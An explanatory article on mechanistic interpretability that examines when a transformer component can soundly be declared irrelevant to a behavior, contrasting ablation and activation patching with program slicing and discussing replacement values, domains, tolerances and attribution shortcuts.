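# When a model component can soundly be declared irrelevant to a behavior

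## What it means for a part of a model to be irrelevant

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Much of the work consists of narrowing down which parts of a network matter for a given behavior. A language model has hundreds of thousands of parts that a researcher could single out, and most of them presumably have little to do with that behavior. Setting a part aside means making an irrelevance claim, which is the claim that replacing the part in a stated way, on a stated set of inputs, leaves the behavior unchanged to within a stated tolerance.

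Interpretability researchers usually support the claim that part of a model is irrelevant to a behavior by removing the part and finding that little changes on some test prompts. People who analyze ordinary computer programs have been discarding irrelevant code since around 1980, but they require that the discarded code could not have affected the behavior they are studying.

### Components and circuits

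Nearly every large language model is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this stack that later circuit research builds on. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it.

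An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one token position to another, so a name early in a sentence can affect the prediction at its end. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons, each of which applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. After the last layer, the model turns the final state of the stream into a score for every possible next token.

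A component is any piece of a model that a researcher can single out and replace. It can be a head, an MLP block, a neuron, a connection between these, or one of the more abstract "features" that researchers extract from a model's activations (the numbers its components produce on a given input). Researchers still disagree about which unit to use, according to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), and the choice affects how much a claim of irrelevance covers. The five models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Declaring one MLP block irrelevant therefore means declaring thousands of neurons irrelevant at once.

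A circuit is a subset of components that, on some researcher's account, carries out a behavior. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. To see what the circuit does by itself, they knocked out the heads outside it by replacing their activations with averages over similar sentences about unrelated people, then checked whether the model still preferred "Mary".

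So claiming that 26 heads make up the circuit also means claiming that the other 118 are unimportant to the task. This second claim gets less attention than the circuit diagram, but Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing such explanations, makes it explicit. Anyone who proposes an explanation that gives some part of the network no role is committed to that part being unimportant for the behavior, so a tester may replace its activation with the one from a random other input. The claim covers only the components that are replaced. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks running, so their circuit doesn't show whether the task needs them.

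Methods also disagree about which components are irrelevant. Li and Subramani ran two automated circuit-finding methods on the same models and tasks. On average, the two circuits for a task shared only about 23% of all the heads and blocks that appeared in either one. A researcher who trusted one method would therefore have ignored many of the components that the other included.

The basic experiment is to replace a component's activation and check whether the model's output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. Run a model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one MLP block's output with the saved output from the first run. If the scores shift from "Rome" toward "Paris", the block has something to do with which landmark the prompt is about. If they don't shift,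 the block may seem irrelevant.

### Program slicing

The stricter tradition starts from the other end. Instead of removing things and watching, it computes a set that is sure to contain everything relevant, and discards only what falls outside. The classic example is program slicing, which Weiser (1981) introduced in *Program Slicing* as a formal version of something programmers already did in their heads while debugging. One of the examples in that paper has five lines:

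```
1  READ(X)
2  IF X < 1
3  THEN Z := 1
4  ELSE Z := 2
5  WRITE(Z)
```

Suppose a programmer cares about the value of Z just before line 5. The slicing algorithm works backward from there. Lines 3 and 4 both assign Z, so both go in the slice. Line 2 assigns nothing, but it determines which of those two lines runs, so it goes in as well. Line 2 depends on X, which line 1 sets, so line 1 also goes in, making every line before line 5 relevant.

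Now suppose the programmer cares about X at line 5 instead. Only line 1 sets X, so the slice is line 1 alone. Lines 2 to 4 can be deleted for this question, although they were needed for the other one, so calling code "irrelevant" means little without specifying what it is irrelevant to. Code that is irrelevant to everything is rare. In a second paper also titled *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1984) sliced 19 student-written compilers of 500 to 900 statements each on every output they produced. On average, only about nine statements per program fell outside all the slices, and these were mostly stubs that returned at once or loops computing statistics that the program never printed.

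The exact definition of a slice in the 1984 paper has two parts. First, a slice is a program that can be obtained from the original by deleting zero or more statements. Second, on every input for which the original halts, the slice also halts, and the chosen variables take the same sequence of values at the chosen line. The second part must hold even though no one has run the program on any of these inputs.

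The condition "whenever the original halts" is needed because a slice can halt when the original does not. Binkley and Gallagher, in a later work also called *Program Slicing*, give a program that sets a variable to 0, enters an endless loop, and has a final line after the loop that sets the variable to 2. The slice on that final value is just the final line, which finishes immediately, although the original never reaches it. Runtime errors cause the same problem. *Relaxed Slicing*, a project that proves slicing correct in the proof assistant Coq, therefore replaces the classic guarantee with a weaker one for programs that may crash or loop forever. Under the weaker guarantee, what the original does, as seen through the chosen variables, is the beginning of what the slice does, and the two agree fully if the original ends normally. Deleting the rest of the program is therefore safe only under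 conditions that someone has to state and check.

The slices described so far are static, which means they assume nothing about the input. A dynamic slice keeps only the lines that affected the result on a particular run. If X is 0 in the five-line program, line 4 never executes, so the dynamic slice drops it. A dynamic slice can also drop a line that does execute. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) gives an example where the static slice is the whole program, which includes a loop that sets a variable to 18 on odd passes and to 17 on even ones. With two passes, the 17 overwrites the 18, so the dynamic slice omits the assignment of 18. The slice for a three-pass run includes that assignment because it supplies the final value.

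Testing a model component on a batch of prompts resembles dynamic slicing much more than static slicing.

### The two errors

An analysis that sorts parts into relevant and irrelevant can go wrong by keeping a useless part or discarding a needed one. Slicing algorithms often keep useless parts, which is harmless. If line 4 of the program above were changed to `Z := 1`, Z would no longer depend on X, but the algorithm would still keep lines 1 and 2 because it tracks only which variables each line uses and sets, not what the line computes.

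A cleverer algorithm would catch that case, but no algorithm can find every useless line in every program. Weiser showed this by placing arbitrary code just before an assignment in a program much like this one. The smallest slice contains the assignment only if that code eventually finishes. An algorithm that always found the smallest slice could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do.

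The algorithm must never drop a line that matters. Program analysts call this property soundness. Smaragdakis, of the University of Athens, defines a sound analysis as one whose claims imply the truth. For example, an analysis that lists the methods a piece of code may call is sound if the code never calls any other. Such a list is an over-approximation because it may also include methods that the code never calls. A static slice is an over-approximation too. Applied to a neural network, soundness would mean never producing false irrelevance, which is declaring a component irrelevant when it matters somewhere in the domain, the full set of inputs that the claim covers.

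In practice, this means treating a part as relevant when its relevance is unknown. When a program calls an outside routine whose code is unavailable, Weiser's method treats the routine as reading and changing every variable it could reach. This enlarges the slice, perhaps unnecessarily, but preserves the guarantee. Taken to the extreme, the policy would keep the whole program, which is always a valid slice of itself but a useless one. The difficulty is excluding some of the program while remaining sound.

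Circuit researchers recognize both errors under other names. Wang and colleagues ask that a circuit be minimal (no useless heads) and complete (no missing ones). The word "complete" can mislead, because in program analysis it usually means free of false alarms, while a circuit that is complete in their sense corresponds to an analysis that is *sound*. Wang and colleagues also report that their own circuit failed the hardest of their tests.

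### Slicing a neural network

Slicing a neural network like a program, by tracing dependencies backward from the output, would be sound but useless because it would return roughly the entire model. Almost everything in the network is connected to everything else. In a transformer, each component adds to a stream that all later layers take as input, so any component can influence any later one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, met this problem in image classifiers and got around it by changing the question. A line of code either affects a result or doesn't, they observe, whereas nearly every neuron affects the output more or less. Their tool, NNSlicer, therefore looks for the neurons that contribute *significantly*. It first records each neuron's average activation over the training data. Then it runs the images of interest and notes how far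 each neuron departs from its average. Finally it works backward from the output, giving each neuron $i$ that feeds into a neuron $n$ a score of

$$\text{contrib}_i = \text{CONTRIB}_n \times \Delta y_n \times w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

where $\text{CONTRIB}_n$ is the score that $n$ already has, $w_i$ is the weight of the connection, and $\Delta y_n$ and $\Delta x_i$ are the two neurons' departures from their averages. The tool ignores the smallest scores, up to a threshold that the user sets, and keeps only the sign of the others, plus or minus one. It adds these up over all the images. Neurons whose total is not zero form the slice.

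This is a reasonable way to estimate importance, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that "slice" implies in Weiser's papers. A neuron that stays at its average activation on the chosen images scores zero, however strongly it would react to a different image. Because the paper's formulas add up signs, a neuron that pushes toward an output on one image and against it on another can also total zero and be dropped, even though it mattered on both images.

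Zhang and colleagues state that NNSlicer is a dynamic slicer, so its slices depend on the samples used to compute them, and they use it for practical tasks such as shrinking models. The shrunken models could reach over 80% accuracy without retraining and outperformed those from other pruning methods, which is a good result for compression. But Tip's dynamic slice gives exactly the right answer on the run it was computed from, while a slice from NNSlicer is not guaranteed to do so even on the images used to compute it.

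### One input against all inputs

Write $b(x)$ for the measured output of the model on input $x$, and $b_{-c}(x)$ for the same measurement after replacing component $c$. Let $D$ be the domain and $\delta$ the tolerance. Then

- $c$ is relevant if $|b(x) - b_{-c}(x)| > \delta$ for *some* $x$ in $D$;
- $c$ is irrelevant if $|b(x) - b_{-c}(x)| \le \delta$ for *every* $x$ in $D$.

A single input can prove relevance. In the five-line program, one run with X equal to 1 shows that line 4 matters to Z, and no further evidence could undo it. A million runs with X equal to 0 reveal nothing about line 4, except that it doesn't matter when X is 0. (Even the proof of relevance is relative to the replacement used. As Redwood Research point out, overwriting a component with enormous numbers would wreck the model whether or not the component held any information the task needed.)

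Møller and Schwartzbach's textbook *Static Program Analysis* (2024) repeats the old rule that testing may reveal errors but cannot show their absence, and adds that an analysis which approximates in the right way can cover every possible execution. Ablation, which replaces a component's activation with something uninformative, is a kind of testing. So is activation patching, the method used in the Louvre and Colosseum experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that activation patching results don't show how a model behaves outside the prompts used. Wang and colleagues drew their sentences from 15 templates, so their findings about the other 118 heads are limited to sentences that fit those templates.

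Testing more prompts helps, but when inputs vary continuously, as pixel brightness does, no finite set of tests can cover every possible input. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) checked circuits in image models using neural network verification, which proves statements about whole regions of inputs. They found that circuits chosen by sampling could match the full model on the tested images but stop matching after a tiny change to one of them.

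## Stating the claim precisely enough to test

It is hard to say what would refute the claim "this head doesn't matter for arithmetic." If someone removes the head and the model gets a sum wrong, a defender of the claim can reply that the sum was unusual, that zero was an unfair replacement for the head's output, or that one error in a thousand doesn't count. The formal condition given above rules out these replies only once someone has specified its terms.

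Researchers often don't state their claims precisely enough to test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a question like "What does this head do?" has no definite answer until the researcher names the quantity they want and the interventions that would measure it. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half can be read as saying more than the evidence supports. They attributed this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable results. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions under which its measurements would support its causal claims.

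### The five parts of a claim

A claim that can be false has to fix five things:

- the component, including how large a unit it is;
- the behavior, with a metric and a tolerance;
- the domain;
- the values that may replace the component;
- what else in the model is intact or removed at the time.

Changing any one of these, with the others held still, can reverse the verdict.

A claim that a component is irrelevant must specify whether the component is the same on every input. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, report that on average more than 12% of the attention heads in 14 models are inactive. Setting those heads' outputs to zero kept accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, within 1% of the original. The experiment chose the heads anew each time the model ran, using scores such as the size of each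 head's output on that input, so it shows that the model can do without some set of heads on each question. Deleting heads permanently requires a single set that the model can do without on every question, and that set could be much smaller than 12% of the heads, or empty.

The result of a test also depends on the size of the unit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five small language models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Each circuit was a list of edges, or connections between individual heads and MLP blocks. When the researchers kept only the listed edges, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower than when they kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge on the list. The looser test keeps those extra edges, so it can't show that they are irrelevant. The difference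 can also go the other way, so there is no simple correction for the choice of unit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the Mary-and-John task. The circuit scored higher when they replaced edges than when they replaced whole components.

For the behavior, Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a striking case. Two methods of deleting weights from the model Gemma-3-4B moved its predictions on math word problems equally far from the original (0.10 nats of KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions). They also changed nearly the same share of its next-token choices. Yet one method cost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other, called Wanda, gained 4.8. If the claim is that accuracy doesn't fall,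 the weights that Wanda deleted were irrelevant. If the claim is that predictions move by less than 0.05 nats, they weren't. (The two-sided condition above would also count a gain of 4.8 points as a change, unless the tolerance were that wide.)

Whether an attention head is judged irrelevant can depend on the domain of the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, which is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting the code but hardly changed the loss (the standard measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia.

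Whether a component counts as irrelevant can depend on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues give an example in a toy transformer that was compiled from a known program instead of trained. The model uses one connection only for the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information that the model needs.

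The claim must also specify the state of the other components. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, removed the half of the 512 units in one layer of a small digit-recognition network whose activations varied least. Asiaee then compared the reduced network with the original while swapping some of the remaining units' values for values from another image. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of trials when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. The removed units therefore contributed almost nothing when most of the remaining units were intact, but much more when about half of them carried the wrong values. The same problem arises when several components of a language model are removed at once.

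### Heads and blocks against neurons

No size of unit seems to give researchers everything they would want from a circuit. Li and Subramani looked for two properties. A circuit should be *consistent*, meaning that mostly the same units recur across examples of a task, and *specific*, meaning that removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. They tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science exam questions.

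Li and Subramani scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples of a task, using an attribution method that estimates the effect of patching a unit from gradients, and kept the top 10% of units for each example. They defined the task's circuit as the units in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

When circuits consisted of attention heads and MLP blocks chosen by an attribution method called EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. With a second attribution method, RelP, the differences were 5.4 and 26.8 points. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros didn't change the pattern.

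Circuits for different tasks contain much the same MLP blocks. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Nearly every task presumably needs some of the neurons in a block. A block will therefore seldom be irrelevant to addition, and learning that it is relevant reveals little about how the model adds.

A task's circuit covered 88.6% of a typical example's own circuit when the units were heads and blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. A researcher who declared every neuron outside the task's circuit irrelevant would therefore discard nearly all the neurons that ranked as important on a typical example.

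In the Mary-and-John task, removing the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also tested learned features instead of neurons in one model, Gemma-2-2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features cut the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example.

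A low attribution score is also weak evidence by itself. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order. At the neuron level, their circuits for the same task shared 16% of the neurons that appeared in either. For heads and blocks, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%, more than the two methods' circuits for the same task did. A score can suggest which components to test, but it would be a mistake to use it in place of testing them.

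### How strong a claim is

"Irrelevant" can mean at least six things, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest:

1. **No path.** No route through the network leads from the component to the output in question.
2. **Constant output.** The component produces the same activation on every input in the domain.
3. **Cancellation.** Replacing the component changes later activations, but on every input the changes cancel before they reach the output.
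4. **Bounded change.** The output changes by at most $\delta$ on every input.
5. **Same decision.** The model's final choice stays the same on every input.
6. **Small average.** The change is small on average over a sample of inputs.

A no-path claim says that a component has no path to the model's output, so it holds for any replacement value, on any domain, and whatever else is removed. Transformer components rarely satisfy it because the residual stream connects almost all of them to the output. One exception is the last layer's output at earlier token positions. No later layer can move that information to the final position, so it can't affect which token the model predicts after the prompt.

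A component can have a constant output but still have a path, or have no path but still vary. If its output is constant across the domain, replacing that output with its value on another input in the domain, or with its average, has no effect. Replacing it with zero may still have an effect, as the position information in the compiled model shows. The output may also no longer be constant if someone alters an earlier component that feeds into this one.

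Irrelevance due to cancellation is more fragile. Suppose component A writes a number to the stream, and a later component B reads that number and writes its negative. Replacing A's number never changes the output, because B cancels the replacement too, even though A's output varies and has a path to later components. But if B is removed, A does affect the output.

Under the conditions just described, each of these three claims implies bounded change with $\delta = 0$. Bounded change does not imply any of the three. For example, if a component's output varies and shifts every score by between 0.01 and 0.02, the change is within a tolerance of 0.1, but none of the three claims holds.

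Bounded change implies a small average change on any sample from the domain, since an average can't exceed the largest value, but it doesn't imply the same decision. If the model answers "yes" whenever a score is above zero, a bound of 0.1 still allows a score of 0.05 to drop below zero. The decision is guaranteed to stay the same only if every score in the domain is further than $\delta$ from the threshold.

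Felicio proves a similar condition for language models that choose the most probable next token. Let total variation be half the sum of the absolute changes in all the tokens' probabilities, which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. For a new token to take the lead, the old leader's loss and the new leader's gain must together cover the gap between them. Neither can exceed the total variation, so

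$$\text{total variation} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the original probabilities of the top two tokens. If these are 0.50 and 0.40, a total variation below 0.05 can't change the choice.

Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, Felicio found that the share of changed choices was typically about equal to the average total variation (the median ratio was 1.05). This pattern isn't guaranteed, and Felicio expects departures from it when a change to the model doesn't act like random noise on its outputs, naming the removal of whole layers as a partial example. Removing a head might be another.

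Making the same decision does not imply that the change is bounded or small on average. If the probability of the leading token falls from 0.95 to 0.55 on every prompt, no choice changes, but every prediction changes substantially.

A small average change doesn't imply any of the other claims, even on the sample. Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name on average. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts individually, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Asiaee's method can extend an average from the sample to the whole distribution behind it by adding a confidence interval, but that interval doesn't limit the largest change.

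### Four prompts

A made-up example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a component contributes +2, −2, +0.1 and −0.1 to a model's score on four prompts, and removing it takes those contributions away.

| Prompt | Score | Component's effect | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| B | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| C | 0.05 | +0.1 | −0.05 |
| D | 3 | −0.1 | 3.1 |

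The mean effect is 0, the mean *absolute* effect is 1.05, and the largest absolute effect is 2. With a tolerance of 0.5, the component is irrelevant by the mean effect but relevant by the other two measures. With a tolerance of 1.5, it is also irrelevant by the mean absolute effect, but it is irrelevant on every prompt only if the tolerance is at least 2.

Now suppose the model answers "yes" when the score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0, the answer flips on prompt C, where the effect is only a twentieth of the largest. If it is 2, no answer flips, so the component is irrelevant to the decision despite its large effects on the score. If it is 4, the answer flips on prompt A. An answer flips exactly when the scores with and without the component fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so we can't tell from the size of an effect whether the answer flips unless we also know how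 close the original score was to the threshold.

Opposite effects cancel in real evaluations too. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compares compressed language models with the originals and finds that overall accuracy usually changes by 2% or less, even though 5% or more of the answers can change. Some right answers become wrong, and a similar number of wrong ones become right. Someone who looked only at accuracy could conclude that compression had removed nothing important.

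### A full claim about one head

"Head 25 in layer 16 does nothing on Wikipedia text" is a loose version of the finding about Llama 2-7B. A full claim could follow this template:

> Replacing [component] with [value], while [state of everything else], changes [metric] by at most [tolerance] on every [input in the domain].

Filled in, with a tolerance and passage length chosen for illustration, it becomes:

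> Replacing the output of head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B with zeros at every token position, while every other component runs normally, changes the average next-token loss by at most 0.01 nats on every 1,000-token passage of Wikipedia.

A single passage could now refute the claim. The head matters a great deal on GitHub, so an article about a sorting algorithm that includes a long code listing would be a good candidate. If the listing pushes the change above 0.01 nats, the claim is false as written and has to be revised to exclude passages with code or allow a wider tolerance.

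The published experiment used samples of text, so it supports a weaker claim, which holds "on average over a random sample of Wikipedia passages". That may be enough for a researcher to describe what the head usually does. To justify deleting the head, the claim must hold for every input in a domain as wide as the text the model will process afterwards.

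## Testing with ablation and patching

Most claims that a language model component is irrelevant are based on finding that replacing it hardly changed the output on some test prompts. The strength of this evidence depends on choices the researcher made before running the model.

### Running a test

Suppose a researcher suspects that one of GPT-2's heads is irrelevant to the Mary-and-John task. A test has five steps:

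1. Choose a set of inputs, and for each one a contrast input that differs from it in some known way.
2. Choose a replacement for the head's activation, such as zeros, its average over many inputs, or its value on the contrast input.
3. Run the model on each input as normal, then run it again with the replacement in place and let everything after the head recompute.
4. Measure how far the output moved, for example by the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John".
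5. Repeat the test on some random heads and compare.

The choice of contrast input determines what information a patching test can detect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the two prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the components that distinguish the two people, but not the components that represent that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring a model. An irrelevance claim needs a wide contrast that varies everything the proposed circuit uses, which is what they recommend for confirming that everything outside the circuit is unimportant.

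The comparison with random components is most useful when a test shows a large effect. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that setting four activations to zero ruined a language model. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations didn't reduce performance, so the damage depended on which activations were zeroed.

Comparing a component with a random one supports a null result less well than a positive one. Most single components of a large model have small effects, so a head that matters no more than a random head could still matter a little. A better control is a component known to matter. If the test can't detect that component's effect, a null result for another component is no evidence that it is irrelevant.

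### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

There is no agreed replacement value for an ablated component. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, note that ablation varies greatly between studies, and that some add random noise to a component's value while others set it to zero.

*Zero ablation* removes everything a component contributes, including anything it contributes on every input. However, later components may never have received a zero there in training, so performance can collapse for reasons unrelated to the task. The post *how to think about activation patching* gives the extreme example of zeroing the input tokens, which will certainly destroy performance, but we learn little from it.

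*Mean ablation* replaces the component's value with its average over some dataset. This removes whatever varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the component's value on another input, often the contrast input, and removes only what differs between the two. Because the model produces this value on some input, it is less likely to give later components inputs unlike those they normally receive, although it may fit badly with the rest of the current prompt.

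Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. Zero and the mean are also constants, so optimal ablation can't do more damage than zero or mean ablation on the data used to choose the constant. It is therefore the easiest of the three tests of irrelevance for a component to pass.

| Replacement | What a null result establishes on the tested inputs | What it leaves open |
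|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The model does as well with nothing from the component | The component may have been close to zero on these inputs anyway |
| Average | The model doesn't need the component's variation around its average | The average itself may be essential |
| Value on another input | The difference between the component's two values doesn't matter | Whatever the two inputs share may be essential |
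| Best constant | Some constant does as well on average | Deleting the component may still do damage |

Deleting a component from a model amounts to zero ablation. A null result from mean or optimal ablation supports only the weaker claim that the component can be replaced with a stored constant.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers can patch between an original prompt and a contrast prompt in either direction. In noising, they run the model on the original prompt, insert an activation from the contrast prompt, and check whether this breaks the behavior. In denoising, they run the model on the contrast prompt, insert an activation from the original prompt, and check whether this restores the behavior.

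A null result from noising shows that the model doesn't need the component's original value while everything else is intact. A null result from denoising shows only that the original value isn't enough by itself to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other and illustrate this with two small circuits.

Suppose a component C gives the right output only if A *and* B carry the right signal. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still wrong, so A looks irrelevant. Noising A breaks the output, which shows that A matters. Now suppose C needs only A *or* B. Noising A alone doesn't break the output, because B still carries the right signal, but denoising A restores the output.

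Patching in both directions catches these two cases but misses others. If C needs any two of three components, patching one changes nothing in either direction, although the output depends on all three. Finding such groups, or backups, requires replacing several components at once.

Denoising is also biased toward late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize", because the neuron's saved value already reflects both words. Denoising the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing from the prompt, even though the neuron depends on the head. A null result from denoising is therefore not by itself evidence that a component is irrelevant. Noising comes closer to testing whether a component can be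 removed without changing the behavior.

### Replacements that keep what matters

A replacement can fail to remove the information a component carries. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI encountered this problem in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which makes circuits small enough to examine one connection at a time.

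In one task, a program creates a variable as either a set or a string. When the variable's name appears again later, the model has to predict whether `.add` or `+=` comes next. The prompts come in pairs that share a variable name and differ only in how the program creates the variable. The name varies from pair to pair.

Part of the model's circuit copies the variable's name to the final token. Both prompts in a pair use the same name, so patching between them leaves the copied name unchanged and makes the copying components look irrelevant. Mean ablation shows that they matter, because an average over the training data doesn't contain this particular name. Gao and colleagues say that patching made good scores substantially easier to get but led to unsatisfying circuits, though they don't quantify the difference.

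Mean ablation is not always the stricter test. Gao and colleagues also tried the standard from Redwood Research's causal scrubbing, which draws replacement values from across the training data, and it was much harder for their circuits to satisfy than mean ablation. Replacing a component's value with one from arbitrary text is a stronger test than using one from a nearly identical prompt.

Mean ablation misses anything a component supplies on every input. The massive activations that Sun and colleagues studied are the clearest measured case. Among about 40,000 activations in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B on a short sentence, the median size was about 0.2, but up to four were far larger, with the largest above 2,000. These massive activations appear at the first token and at the first period or line break, and they are nearly the same whatever the text is about.

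Sun and colleagues replaced these few activations in the layer where they first appear. They then measured perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |

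These activations are irrelevant under mean ablation but among the most important numbers in the model under zero ablation. Both results are correct, because the model doesn't use the small variation in the activations but does need their large constant value, which attracts attention from later layers. Deleting the activations on the basis of the mean-ablation result alone would therefore break the model.

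### Effects that run through normalization

Some null results come from looking for an effect in the wrong place. A transformer normalizes its final residual stream, then multiplies the result by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for each token. In GPT-2, the normalization step, called LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

Direct logit attribution is a popular shortcut that avoids ablation. It multiplies a component's output by the unembedding to see which tokens' logits the component raises or lowers. This treats the LayerNorm divisor as fixed, although the component's output affects it.

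Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which act through this gap. These neurons write large vectors in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, so direct logit attribution shows almost no effect. But the large vectors increase the divisor, which shrinks every other contribution. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 4 and 2, doubling the divisor changes the scores to 2 and 1 and lowers the top token's probability from 0.88 to 0.73. The model becomes less confident, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

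To measure this, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average value and recorded the change in loss twice, once letting the LayerNorm divisor change and once holding it fixed. The two measurements didn't differ significantly for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some of those cases, the effect with a fixed divisor was a small fraction of the total.

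The strongest of these neurons is active when the model repeats text it has already seen. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model the same 100 tokens twice and, during the second pass, fixed the neuron's activation at its average from the first. This lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) also supports this account. It describes versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, in which the same neurons remain, with the same large weights, but can no longer affect the output by this route.

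A researcher could miss these neurons even with a proper ablation. Removing one seldom changes the model's top token, so a test that checks only that token would also find no effect. Declaring the neurons irrelevant on that basis would be a serious mistake if the model's confidence has to reflect its uncertainty.

### Gradient shortcuts

Ablating components one at a time takes at least one run of the model for each, which is impractical when there are billions to test. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) point out that a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involves 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron once per token.

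Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the contrast prompt, and $\nabla_a L$ the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure $L$ changes as each number in $a$ changes. The estimated effect of patching is

$$\hat{I} = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a L$$

Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every component on a pair of prompts. The formula assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a'$. A null result therefore shows only that the output is flat near $a$ in the direction of $a'$, and the output may still change farther from $a$.

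Kramár and colleagues identify two common ways in which the straight-line estimate misses a real cause, one of which involves attention. A head's attention to a token follows an S-shaped curve in the token's score, flat at both ends. In a made-up example, a token's score is 6, which gives an attention weight of 0.998. If the contrast prompt lowers the score to −2, the weight drops to 0.12, a fall of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, so the straight-line estimate predicts a fall of only 0.02, about 44 times too small.

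Even exact patching can miss an effect on the flat part at the bottom of the curve. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. An ordinary patch may not raise the score that far, but a direction trained to change the output can. Ruling out every replacement that could do so takes a worst-case analysis, which sampling can't provide.

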